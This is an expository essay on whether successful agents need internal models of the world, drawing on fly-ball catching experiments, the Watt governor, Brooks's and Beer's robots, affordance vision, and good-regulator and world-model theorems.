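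An earlier experiment hid the ball for longer. In *Catching What We Can't See* (Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti, 2012), 24 people used a mouse to move an on-screen outfielder under a falling ball, then clicked to catch it. During the descent, the ball sometimes began to move as if weightless, or as if gravity had doubled. People could see the ball all the way down in one session, but in the other it vanished half a second after any such change and stayed hidden for 0.75 to 1.25 seconds until it landed.

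The average timing errors in the second of their two experiments were as follows.

| | Weightless | Normal gravity | Double gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball visible | 30 ms early | on time | 3 ms early |
| Ball hidden | 390 ms early | 121 ms early | 55 ms late |

People clicked far too early for the weightless ball, as if they expected it to speed up on the way down. If they had assumed that a hidden ball would keep its last visible speed, they would have clicked on time for the weightless ball and late for the others.

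Participants who did the hidden session first clicked at about the right time under normal gravity and too late under double gravity, as someone who assumed normal gravity would. Those who had watched the altered balls in full about a month earlier clicked too early under normal gravity and at almost the right time under double gravity. The earlier session had apparently shifted their expectation towards stronger gravity, and the shift had lasted for weeks.

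Moving a mouse is not much like running, and hardly anyone caught a hidden ball. Even so, the pattern of errors is difficult to explain by online control, because a hidden ball sends no light to the eye. A Gibsonian can say that people continue an action they have already begun. Aguado and López-Moliner ask how long they should continue, and something has to determine when they click.

### Balls that are out of reach

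Fielders often give up on a ball early, and the optical strategy has trouble explaining how they know when to do so. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, take an ecological approach to this question and treat catchability as an affordance. Under Chapman's rule, fielders can tell that a ball is uncatchable only if they are already running flat out and the optical acceleration still isn't zero. At any lower speed, they can tell from the acceleration that they need to speed up, but not by how much. A ball 1 metre up and 1 metre away has the same elevation angle as one 10 metres up and 10 metres away, but the two call for very different runs.

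Six people with long experience of ball sports chased tennis balls in a gymnasium and called "no" as soon as they realised they couldn't reach one. In the 218 analysed trials where they called, they did so on average 1.42 seconds after launch and at 46% of their top running speed, though they were sometimes standing still. They had exceeded 90% of their top speed beforehand in only two of these trials, so they were not discovering that a ball was out of reach by running as fast as they could.

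The calls in the study were assumed to be accurate, but people who have called "no" tend to stop running, so some of the balls may have been catchable. Even so, the callers were using something other than optical acceleration. Either an estimate of the landing point or some richer pattern in the light could explain the calls, and Postma and colleagues hope to find such a pattern. Until someone identifies one, the representationalist has the better explanation.

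Delays are another difficulty for Chapman's rule. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009), in *Catching fly balls*, noted that earlier studies of the rule had ignored the time a fielder takes to react and pick up speed, and they built both delays into a simulated catcher. Aguado and López-Moliner conclude from this and similar simulations that the rule, applied to what the fielder sees at each moment, doesn't match real catches once the delays are included. They think at least a little prediction is necessary to compensate.

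### A catcher that works with estimates

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) studied a simulated catcher rather than people. They programmed it to do everything that the optical strategies are supposed to make unnecessary, and observed how it ran.

The catcher estimates the position and speed of the ball and of itself, and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. Its observations are noisy, especially when the ball is off to one side of its view. At every step, it uses a model of the ball's flight to plan the body and gaze movements most likely to end in a catch for the least effort. It carries out the first movement, looks again and makes a new plan.

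In one test the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from the landing point. It ran along a curve, as people do. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, as Chapman's rule requires. The horizontal direction to the ball stayed constant to within 5 degrees, and the ball's optical path was straight. The catcher obeyed every one of the proposed rules about as closely as human fielders do. Yet, as Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, emphasise, it neither measures nor represents any of the angles that the rules mention. (Constantin Rothkopf also worked on the original model.)

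So the fact that a fielder's movements fit Chapman's rule is poor evidence that the fielder is using it. The simulation also cannot show that people have the simulated catcher's estimates in their heads, because a runner using only the rule would take much the same path. Nor does one agent's success with a model prove that every successful agent needs one.

The two kinds of runner behave differently when the ball is going too far for the catcher to reach by running backwards. The catcher then turns away from the ball, sprints, and turns round again later to find it. All the optical rules fail in this case, even in the last moments when it is watching the ball again. Mays made his catch this way, and soccer and American football players run onto long passes in the same way. A player who has turned away from the ball cannot be cancelling its optical acceleration, so good measurements of people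 in this situation would be more useful than another study of balls they can watch all the way.

### Gravity as a representation or a fixed setting

If people do have something inside them that is set to Earth's gravity, it might be a representation of gravity, or it might be a setting like the length of a clock's pendulum. A pendulum clock keeps time on Earth because its maker chose a length that suits Earth's gravity. On the Moon it would run at about 40% of its proper speed, because the length is wrong for the Moon. We can explain this error without supposing that anything in the clock represents gravity.

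There is a good argument for treating the human case the same way. Gravity has been practically constant throughout human evolution and every fielder's life, so nothing in a brain could have varied with it. A fixed setting for gravity therefore carries no information about gravity and fails even the weakest of Baker and colleagues' standards. A radical enactivist can add that practice under constant gravity has shaped the connections between eye and leg, and that this is enough to explain why they work badly in a headset. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards a similar view of their own model, preferring to think of its value for gravity as a description of the environment in which people see rather than a quantity stored in the visual system.

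The argument that the value is a representation starts from how flexibly people use it. They rely on it more when the ball is hidden than when they can see it, and a month-old memory of strange balls can shift it, whereas a pendulum does nothing like this. The fitted formula also averages an expected gravity with a gravity picked up from the light, so Matthen's argument that averaging sight and touch requires content applies here too. People time their catches well because the value corresponds to the real strength of gravity, and badly in a headset because it doesn't, so on Shea's account of content the value also represents gravity and can misrepresent it.

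But the formula is the researchers' description of the behaviour, and they had to weight it differently for running than for pressing the button. Two separately tuned habits would explain that difference at least as well as one stored value that people rely on to different degrees. An experiment in which people practised only running under altered gravity could help decide between these explanations. If their timing of hidden balls then changed to match, a single stored value would be the better explanation. If only their running changed, separate habits would be.

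The landing point is a stronger candidate than gravity for something a fielder represents, because it differs from one throw to the next, the ball has not yet reached it, and the fielder can be wrong about it by a measurable distance. But Aguado and López-Moliner's equations imply that, as long as gravity is constant and the ball is a familiar size, the light at launch specifies where the ball will land. Gibsonians can therefore reply that the fielder sees the landing point as directly as a walker sees that a gap is wide enough to walk through. On that view, even a fielder who predicts needs no representation, since the prediction is just a response to a pattern in the light.

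That answer works only while the ball is in view. Bosco and colleagues' participants sometimes clicked a second or more after the ball had vanished, and the timing of their clicks depended on how it had been moving. Something in the participants had to preserve the effect of the ball's motion until they clicked.

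## Machines built to act without a model of the world

A builder can list every part of a machine, whereas nobody can list the parts between a fielder's eyes and legs, so arguments about what happens there have to rely on how fielders run. If a machine does a job and nothing in it represents the world, the job doesn't require representations. Animals might still use representations to do the same job, just as birds flap their wings even though aeroplanes show that flight doesn't require it. The best-known machines in this debate are decades old, and people still disagree about whether some of their parts are representations.

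### The Watt governor

A steam engine speeds up when its fire burns hotter or its load gets lighter. To keep the flywheel turning at a constant speed, James Watt adapted a device from windmills. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards and up, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the spindle slows down, the arms drop and the linkage opens the valve.

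In a 1995 article, the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used the governor as a model for how minds might work. He compared it with an imaginary computer doing the same job. The computer would measure the engine's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change needed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. Watt's device has no such steps. If the spindle turns at speed Ω and the arms have length l, their angle θ from the vertical obeys

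acceleration of θ = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r × (rate of change of θ).

The first term is the outward effect of the spindle's rotation, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction. When the arms are steady, the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(lΩ²). Half-metre arms settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute. The angle of the arms sets the valve, which in turn affects the engine's speed, so all three change together continuously. Van Gelder concluded that the governor controls the speed without representing it.

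The philosopher William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the arms stands in for the speed of the flywheel, because the valve uses it that way. A flywheel's speed can't open or close a valve by itself, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something a linkage could act on.

Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel thinks this is only because the device is so simple, and that anyone explaining it to a puzzled newcomer would start with how the arms register the speed. Van Gelder also objected that the arms take time to rise, so their angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily. But a representation can be out of date, and Bechtel counts the lag as a partial misrepresentation.

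Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine determine each other at every moment, which makes representation "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool". This is not convincing, because a driver who watches the speedometer also keeps changing the speed it shows, and the needle still represents the speed. Van Gelder's own equation for the arms takes the engine's speed as given, and he uses another equation for how the speed changes. His mathematics therefore divides the system at much the same place as Bechtel does.

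The governor's arms fit Baker and colleagues' criteria for a representation well. Their angle carries information about the engine's speed, the information is useful for keeping that speed constant, and the linkage can act on it directly. Lifting the arms by hand would close the valve, so the system also uses this information. In the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a long-time admirer of van Gelder's argument was partly persuaded by Bechtel.

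However, the float in a toilet cistern passes the same tests, since its height tracks the water level and controls the inlet valve. If representations are this common, finding them in brains is not a major discovery. Bechtel's argument also doesn't settle whether brains have content, because the governor's arms, unlike brains, got their function from an engineer, as Dretske's fuel gauge did.

Anthony Chemero has asked what talk of representation adds once the equations describe everything the governor does. One answer is that a representational explanation also applies to other devices. If an engineer replaced the arms with a small generator whose voltage rose with the speed, the equations would no longer apply, but Bechtel's explanation would. This is a real but modest gain, since calling the arms or the generator a "speed sensor" would cover both devices equally well.

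Van Gelder argued more broadly in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998) that cognitive agents are dynamical systems. Randall Beer, a leading figure in applying dynamics to behaviour, argues in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the idea of a dynamical system is by itself too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. The governor supports his view, because people who think it uses representations and people who deny this can accept the same equations.

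### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks aimed to build machines that moved around ordinary rooms without a central model. Traditionally, a robot built a description of its surroundings, planned its movements from it, and then acted. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, objected that "the world is its own best model". He argued that the world is always up to date and complete, so a robot only has to sense the right things often enough.

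Brooks built his robots' control systems in layers, each linking sensing to action. In his first robot, Allen, the bottom layer avoided obstacles. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from whatever had caused it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. With a wall 1 metre ahead and a chair 2 metres to the left, the wall's push would be four times as strong as the chair's, so Allen would back away, veering about 14 degrees to the right. The next layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so, and the top layer headed for distant places. The upper layers could override the direction chosen below them, but obstacle avoidance kept running.

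A later robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its modules sent each other no messages. One module found a can and turned the robot until its arm lined up with the can. The arm began to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in Herbert's hand, the robot took it and drew back its arm as if it had found the can itself.

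Herbert is good evidence for Brooks's slogan. Most engineers would have had the can-finder send the arm a message, but Herbert's arm started searching when the wheels stopped. The drawback is that the arm would presumably also start searching if the wheels stopped for some other reason, though that hardly matters for collecting cans.

It is more doubtful that these robots have no representations at all. Brooks calls Allen's sonar pushes an "internal representation". Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's robots have as much or as little representation as traditional ones, and that Brooks gave up central control rather than representation. Brooks later said much the same. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study named after one of his papers, quotes his complaint that critics had misread him. He said he had rejected traditional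 schemes of representation and explicit goals but allowed for "partial models of the world".

Toto, a robot from Brooks's group, did have a model of the world. It followed walls and corridors using twelve sonars and a compass. At each new landmark, a small group of processes in its control system became the "place" for that landmark, and links formed between neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to send Toto to one of these places, activity spread from that place through the links and guided the robot there. The network was a map, although no central program read it. It could guide Toto towards corridors beyond the range of its sonars because its links matched the layout of the building. The robot in the group that had to deal with absent things therefore used an internal representation of them.

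Brooks expected reasoning to be simple to add once a creature could get around. Insects appeared about 450 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, so moving and sensing seem to have taken most of evolutionary time to develop. He recognised that the same dates could mean symbols were the crucial invention, since progress was so fast once they appeared. He replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That may have been true in 1990, but it is weak evidence about evolution. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but thought there was a limit to what a creature could do without concepts.

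### Beer's circle-catchers

Brooks's group decided how their robots would work. Beer instead specified a simulated body, a task and the layout of a small neural network, and let artificial evolution set the strengths of the connections. He published the design in 1996 and asked whether such an agent would contain "circle" and "diamond" detectors. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a course paper at MIT, Paul Fitzpatrick evolved new agents to Beer's design and analysed how one of them worked.

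The agent slides left and right along the floor while an object falls towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven sensors measure distance along rays that fan out upwards. They feed five inner neurons, all connected to one another, and these drive two motor neurons. Each neuron's activity, y, follows the rule

τ × (rate of change of y) = −y + weighted input from other neurons + sensor input.

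Without input, the activity falls to about 37% of its starting value in a time τ, so a neuron with a large τ keeps a trace of what has just happened. Fitzpatrick started with 100 random networks, kept the better performers and changed them slightly at random. After several thousand generations, one network could do the task.

The successful agent first moved towards the object, whatever its shape, and then either stayed with it or moved away. Fitzpatrick found that his agent distinguished circles from diamonds by their width, whereas Beer had suggested that such agents might distinguish smooth objects from pointed ones. The circles were 30 units across, and the diamonds, which had sides of 30, were 30√2, or 42.4, units from corner to corner. When Fitzpatrick enlarged a circle to 42.4 units, the agent moved away from it, and when he shrank a diamond to 30 units across, the agent stayed with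 it. Only two of the seven sensors made much difference to the choice. The agent's movement towards the object made the timing of these two sensors depend on the object's width, so that their active periods overlapped for a diamond but were separated by a gap for a circle.

Every inner neuron's activity correlated with the object's width, so correlation couldn't identify a detector. Fitzpatrick therefore gave each inner neuron a small push at different moments. Pushing three of them had little effect, but pushing either of the other two between about steps 50 and 100 could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle. If the object started on the agent's other side, the mirror-image pair of neurons mattered instead. Fitzpatrick concluded that the agent had no representation in the conventional sense. He preferred to call the critical moment a bifurcation, a point where a small difference sends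 a system down one of two diverging paths.

Not all of his reasons are strong. A state that matters only briefly, and in different neurons on different occasions, might still be a representation. Bechtel cites neuroscientists who think the neurons involved in a representation can change over time. By Baker and colleagues' standards, a push that reverses the agent's choice is some evidence that the agent uses the state. But a push also decides which way a coin balanced on its edge will fall, and the coin represents nothing. It would be stronger evidence if setting the two neurons to their normal values for a circle made the agent treat a diamond as a circle.

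Another agent that Fitzpatrick evolved had a neuron whose activity was high for diamonds and low for circles. Evolution can therefore solve the same task with or without such a detector, so an animal's success at a task does not show whether it has one. The task was also easy. When Fitzpatrick made the circles and diamonds equally wide, the best agent he could evolve was not very reliable.

In 2003 Beer published his own detailed analysis of a circle-catcher. He asked where the agent would settle if the object stayed still at a given position, and how that resting state changed as the object fell. Because the object keeps moving, the agent never has time to reach the state it is heading for. Zednik (2011) regards this analysis as close to an ordinary mechanistic explanation, which breaks a system into parts and describes what each does. He thinks researchers might still look for representations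 in such a system.

Beer did look for information in a later agent, which he and Paul Williams evolved to judge the size of a falling object relative to an earlier one. They published two analyses of it in 2015. The information analysis traced how information about the objects moved through the agent and was combined to make its decision. The dynamical analysis described the same process as paths through the agent's possible states. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer calls the two kinds of mathematics "lenses" and says that neither is the right approach to cognition.

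That is sensible advice to scientists, but the task also matters to the dispute. The agent can no longer sense the first object when the second falls, so it can respond correctly only because something in it still depends on the first object's size. Measuring that dependence in bits shows a correlation, as it would with tree rings, but the agent's decision relies on this one. So this agent comes closer than the circle-catcher to having an inner stand-in, however we describe its workings.

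Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, draw a narrower lesson from Beer's approach. Some materials that we need not regard as having minds can do things that researchers have assumed require internal representations. These examples show that the assumption is wrong for those behaviours, but they leave open how people produce them.

### From pixels to "sittable"

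*In Defense of the Direct Perception of Affordances* (Fouhey, Wang and Gupta, 2015) reports an attempt to build direct perception as Gibson described it. Computer-vision programs usually found places to sit in a photograph by identifying the furniture or reconstructing the room in three dimensions, and then working out where a person could sit. Fouhey, Wang and Gupta trained two programs to go straight from the pixels to labels such as "sittable". One was a neural network, and the other matched patches of the image to learned templates. The researchers compared both with programs that first estimated object types or the directions in which surfaces faced.

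The table gives the best score in each group, on a scale from 0 to 100. A program scores well by finding the right parts of an image with few false alarms. For the last column, the researchers supplied the correct object types or surface directions.

| Action | Straight from pixels | Through estimated objects or surfaces | Through correct objects or surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 88.6 | 82.1 | 93.1 |
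| Sitting upright | 37.3 | 28.1 | 56.2 |
| Reaching with the feet | 71.7 | 65.8 | 82.5 |
| Reaching with the hands | 56.6 | 55.6 | 69.4 |
| Lying down | 82.1 | 74.4 | 90.4 |

The direct programs did better for every action, most clearly for sitting. Fouhey and colleagues blame the intermediate step in the other programs. Someone looking for a surface to put a cup on can safely confuse a nightstand with a table, but not with a wall. Training a program to name objects penalises both mistakes equally, and the next stage often can't correct them. However, the last column shows that an accurate intermediate description would have been better than none, so the result favours skipping a step that the vision programs of 2015 did badly.

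The neural network also had hidden layers between the pixels and the labels. Fouhey and colleagues still call it direct, because they define direct perception as a one-way process without intermediate results that designers specified in advance and people can readily interpret, such as "chair". They add that a network with fewer layers can often do about as well, so the layers may only make learning easier.

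This definition depends too much on what people find easy to interpret. Each hidden layer carries information about the image that the next layer uses. On Baker and colleagues' criteria, these layers can contain representations even if nobody has a word for what they represent. A shallower network could do the same job, but that doesn't change how this one works. To apply Ullman's test for directness, someone would have to check whether the layers contain meaningful steps.

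The system also departs from Gibson in its training and its input. Its training labels came from a program that used depth measurements to model each room as a set of 10-centimetre cubes, then checked where a human figure would fit with the right support. The network labelled new photographs without such a model, but it had learned from labels that depended on one. Its input was a still photograph, the kind of snapshot that Gibson thought had misled theories of perception.

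### Controllers that learn from their own actions

Reinforcement learning seems a better match for enactivism, because the agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Rafiee and Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, argue in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that reinforcement learning shares the enactivists' emphasis on continual interaction but lacks important parts of the enactive view. They quote Brooks's slogan with approval.

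Yet several of the methods they discuss, including world models, predict how an agent's actions will change what it senses. In one framework that Sutton helped develop, an agent learns subtasks and, as it improves at them, refines its model of how its actions affect what it perceives. This research therefore keeps Brooks's emphasis on interaction but uses the predictive models he hoped to avoid.

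Rafiee and Sutton's own example suggests why. They contrast a system trained on video, which may predict that a traffic light will turn from green to yellow to red, with an enactive system that can act to change the situation, for instance by pressing the button at a crossing. But if a system presses the button because it predicts that the traffic will stop, it has an internal model in the sense used here. An enactivist could reply that pressing the button might be a trained habit. That reply is more plausible for a familiar crossing than for a new one where the system presses the right button without trial and error.

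Rafiee and Sutton argue from how these systems work and do not test whether a trained controller has formed a model that nobody built into it. Knowing all the parts helps less here than it did with the governor, because training sets the connections and nobody chose what each one does. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) mention recent work on extracting world models from agents trained on many tasks. They also prove that an observer can attribute a model to any successful regulator, though the model may be trivial. To find out whether a controller uses such a model, researchers have to alter the relevant states and see whether its actions change accordingly, as Fitzpatrick began to do with a network of fourteen neurons.

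## Mathematical proofs about whether a successful agent must have a model

If someone builds a machine that does a job without a model of the world, that proves the job doesn't require one. Proving that a job does require a model is harder, because it means ruling out every machine without one, including those nobody has built. This takes a mathematical proof, and researchers have been attempting such proofs since at least 1970.

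### The good regulator theorem

The first well-known attempt came from cybernetics, the study of control. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that a brain must model its surroundings to succeed in keeping its owner alive. One of their examples of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, who must adjust for the bird's angle of approach and the wind. They count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. This is an odd measure of success, since it rates a hunter who always misses as highly as one who always hits.

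Suppose the hunter sometimes aims ahead of the bird and sometimes straight at it in exactly the same situation, and the two aims have different outcomes. The outcomes would be more predictable if the hunter always chose the aim that leads to the more common one. So a hunter whose outcomes are already as predictable as possible varies the aim in the same situation only when this doesn't affect the outcome. The simplest such hunter always responds to the same situation in the same way, which makes the response a mathematical function of the situation. Conant and Ashby call this a model. They admit that other regulators can succeed equally well without being models, but consider them unnecessarily complex.

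The theorem proves much less than its title suggests, because it counts any function of the situation as a model, even one that ignores the situation. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at a fixed angle, such as 63 degrees. That angle counts as a function of the hole's position, but nobody would call it a model of that position. Even so, psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have cited the theorem as proof that brains or robots need internal models.

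Control theorists later proved stricter versions, in which the controller's state has to differ whenever the state of the world does. Thobani thinks these are still too weak, because a real model has to make predictions that an agent can use to guide its actions. The length of a bicycle's suspension spring varies with the height of the ground under the wheel, and on a suitable description the spring meets the stricter conditions, but the bicycle doesn't use it to predict the ground.

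Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds that Conant and Ashby's proof assumes the regulator knows the system perfectly, so a regulator that just copies its input would count as a model. Wentworth proves a more interesting result about agents that receive information at one time and have to act on it later.

Suppose a rat smells either almond or mint at the entrance to a maze. After almond, there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the left, and after mint a 60% chance. Further in, where it can no longer smell anything, the rat learns how big the cheese would be on each side and then chooses. If the sizes are always equal, it should go left after either smell, and it only has to remember "left". But suppose the cheese is sometimes three times as big if it is on the right. Left is then still better after almond (an average of 0.9 units of cheese against 0.3), but right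 is better after mint (1.2 against 0.6). A rat that always makes the best choice must therefore remember something that differs between the two smells. Wentworth shows that if the later choices are varied enough, the agent's memory must differ whenever the probabilities do. If it is also better to store less information, the best memory holds those probabilities and nothing else.

### Beliefs in a thermostat

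Virgo and colleagues also sought a theorem about every good regulator, but they changed what it means to have a model. They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled systems. At each step, the agent's state determines an action, the action changes the environment, and the environment produces a sensor reading that changes the agent's state.

Take a thermostat with two states, on and off. The room warms by 1 °C a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat switches on when the room cools to 20 °C and off when it warms to 24 °C. An observer first chooses a "good set", the combinations of thermostat state and temperature that count as success. Suppose it contains every combination with a temperature from 19 to 25 °C, the range Virgo and colleagues use as an example.

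The thermostat and the room can be in the good set but about to leave it, as when the heater is on at 25 °C and the room will reach 26 °C a minute later. The observer therefore looks for a "regulating set", a part of the good set that the thermostat and the room never leave once they are in it. One regulating set consists of "on" with temperatures from 20 to 23 °C and "off" with temperatures from 21 to 24 °C.

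The observer can read each state of the thermostat as a belief. "On" means the temperature is somewhere from 20 to 23 °C, and "off" means it is somewhere from 21 to 24 °C. These beliefs change sensibly. Someone who believed the room was at 20 to 23 °C would expect it to be at 21 to 24 °C after a minute of heating. If the sensor doesn't register 24 °C, that leaves 21 to 23 °C, which falls within the "on" range. If it does, the thermostat switches off and takes on the "off" belief. A person would then know the temperature was exactly 24 °C, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details as long as its new belief includes every temperature that the old belief and the reading leave open.

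They prove that if an agent has a regulating set, an observer can always use it to attribute beliefs to the agent that update consistently and always imply the goal is being met. They also prove the converse, that an agent with such beliefs about its environment is a good regulator of it.

The theorem covers every regulator because its definition of a model is so broad. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one belief to it, roughly that the door is where it should be, and this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as new clues turn up. Many artificial agents, including Beer's, fall somewhere in between, and the theorem doesn't measure how trivial a given agent's model is.

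The model also depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. For the same thermostat, the observer could have chosen the larger set that pairs "on" with 19 to 24 °C and "off" with 20 to 25 °C. The thermostat would then have vaguer beliefs, and nothing about how it works makes either interpretation the correct one. But the observer's choice is limited, because a thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats a hot room and lets a cold one cool, has no regulating set for this goal.

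Enactivists can accept all of this. Virgo and colleagues themselves suggest that their models may have more in common with the meaning that enactivists say organisms make by staying alive than with the models of traditional cognitive science. The thermostat's beliefs also look much like what Egan calls a gloss. Suppose someone opens a window and the room cools to 15 °C with the heater on. The observer can say that the thermostat falsely believes the room is at 20 to 23 °C. A radical enactivist will say that the room got cold, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the observer's description.

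### What an agent's choices reveal

A stronger theorem would show that an agent's behaviour depends on the actual facts about its surroundings, regardless of how an observer interprets that behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to prove such a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They were responding to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model, and to the many artificial agents that engineers have since trained without building in a model.

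In their setting, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate, δ, which means that for every goal up to a given depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have.

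Richens and colleagues show how an outsider could infer facts about the world from such an agent's choices. Suppose a robot succeeds in driving up a certain ramp on 70% of its tries. The outsider gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then reach the top at most k times in 25 tries, or press a blue button and then reach the top more than k times in 25 tries. The robot can't affect its luck on the ramp, so it can only improve its chance of achieving the goal by choosing the right button.

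When k is 17, the red option succeeds with probability 0.49 and the blue one with probability 0.51, so blue is the better choice. When k is 18, red succeeds with probability 0.66, so red is better. The outsider raises k one step at a time, sees the robot switch from blue to red at 18, subtracts a half from 18 and divides by 25. This gives 0.70, the ramp's true success rate, without the outsider trying the ramp or opening up the robot. Repeating the procedure for every action in every state gives a complete set of estimates, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model.

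If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each try on the ramp takes two sub-goals and the button takes one, so 25 tries make a goal of depth 51. For an agent with no failures and a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 50), or 0.1. At depth 201, it is at most √(0.5 ÷ 200), or 0.05. Even for an agent with only a quarter of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.75), the error at depth 201 is at most 0.1, the same bound as for a perfect agent at depth 51.

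The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the robot falls off the ramp once in a hundred tries, the error at depth 51 can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability of a fall. A very capable agent can therefore know almost nothing about unlikely outcomes.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The method seems fairly robust, since it gave these results even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents worked by learning a model and planning with it, so the experiment shows only that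 the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. Testing it on agents built without a model would have been more interesting.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) analyses each transition separately. If an agent does well enough on the goals that test the ramp, its choices give a reliable estimate for the ramp, even if they reveal little about the stairs. This version fits the partial models that Brooks allowed.

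A second theorem in Richens and colleagues' paper supports the enactivists. It concerns agents that are perfect at bringing about immediate outcomes but can do nothing beyond that. Suppose such a robot takes the ramp rather than the stairs when it has to be upstairs at the next time step. The ramp might work 90% of the time and the stairs 80%, or 20% and 10%, or the two might be equally good. The robot's choice is consistent with all of these, so no procedure can extract a useful estimate of the probabilities from it.

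The first theorem's bound is also meaningless when n is 1, so it implies nothing about agents that pursue only one sub-goal at a time. Depth is the number of sub-goals, regardless of how long they take, so catching a fly ball is a single sub-goal even though it takes several seconds of continuous adjustment. These theorems therefore give no reason to think that a fielder needs a model of the ball's flight. They apply to agents that can take on long and varied series of tasks, which Brooks's robots could not do.

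### Agents that randomise or can't see where they are

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state of the world. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that randomises might press each button some of the time, so the outsider looks for the point where red becomes the more likely choice. This works only if the failure rate is below a half, because an agent that always tossed a coin between the buttons would still have at least half the best possible chance of success, and the outsider would learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also looser for agents that randomise. For a probability of 0.5 and no failures, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.18 at depth 51 and 0.07 at depth 201.

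Cifuentes shows that simpler questions can be enough, at least for agents that don't randomise. In the original procedure, each option covers a huge number of sequences, since 12 successes in 25 tries can occur in 5.2 million orders. Cifuentes compares two sequences at a time. A perfect robot that knows the ramp works 70% of the time will bet on three successes in a row (probability 0.34) over a single failure (0.30), but on a single failure over four successes in a row (0.24). We can infer from these two choices alone that the ramp's success rate is between 0.68 and 0.72.

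The result for agents that can't see everything holds even if every place looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals in the proof have no deadline. Once the robot has pressed a button, it can wander at random, because it will eventually have tried the ramp 25 times. It might achieve its goal without ever being able to tell that it has. It only needs to know which button to press, and that requires knowing how reliable the ramp is.

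This happens because the goals are about the true state of the world. If they were about what the agent observes, an agent that saw everything as alike would not need to know anything about the ramp. Cifuentes also thinks the result might fail if agents were penalised for taking too long. Animals have deadlines, so it is hard to say how much we can learn about them from this extension.

### Does the agent use the model?

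An enactivist can reply that the outsider asks the questions, notices when the robot switches buttons and calculates 0.70, and that this doesn't show the robot uses the number. Someone can likewise work out a tree's age from its rings, though the tree makes no use of the number. Richens and colleagues concede this point, since they say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use".

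This is a correct criticism of the proof. A robot could contain nothing but an enormous table that lists what to do for every goal in every situation. If the entries are good enough, the outsider will also recover 0.70 by questioning this robot, although it never predicts anything and no part of it stands for the ramp's reliability. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the robot has useful information about the ramp, but the theorem doesn't establish that any inner state holds that information in a form the rest of the robot can use.

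The comparison with tree rings is less fair. A tree would grow just as well if nobody could read its rings, whereas the robot would fail at many of its goals if its choices didn't fit the ramp. It is also hard to believe that any real agent could be a table. In a world with 20 states, there are 3.2 million ways to visit five states in order, and that counts only one simple kind of goal. With five actions, the same world has at most 2,000 transition probabilities, so an agent that stored those and worked out what to do from them would need far less memory than a table. This argument from economy is not part of the proof, but it makes an inner model the more likely explanation of very flexible behaviour.

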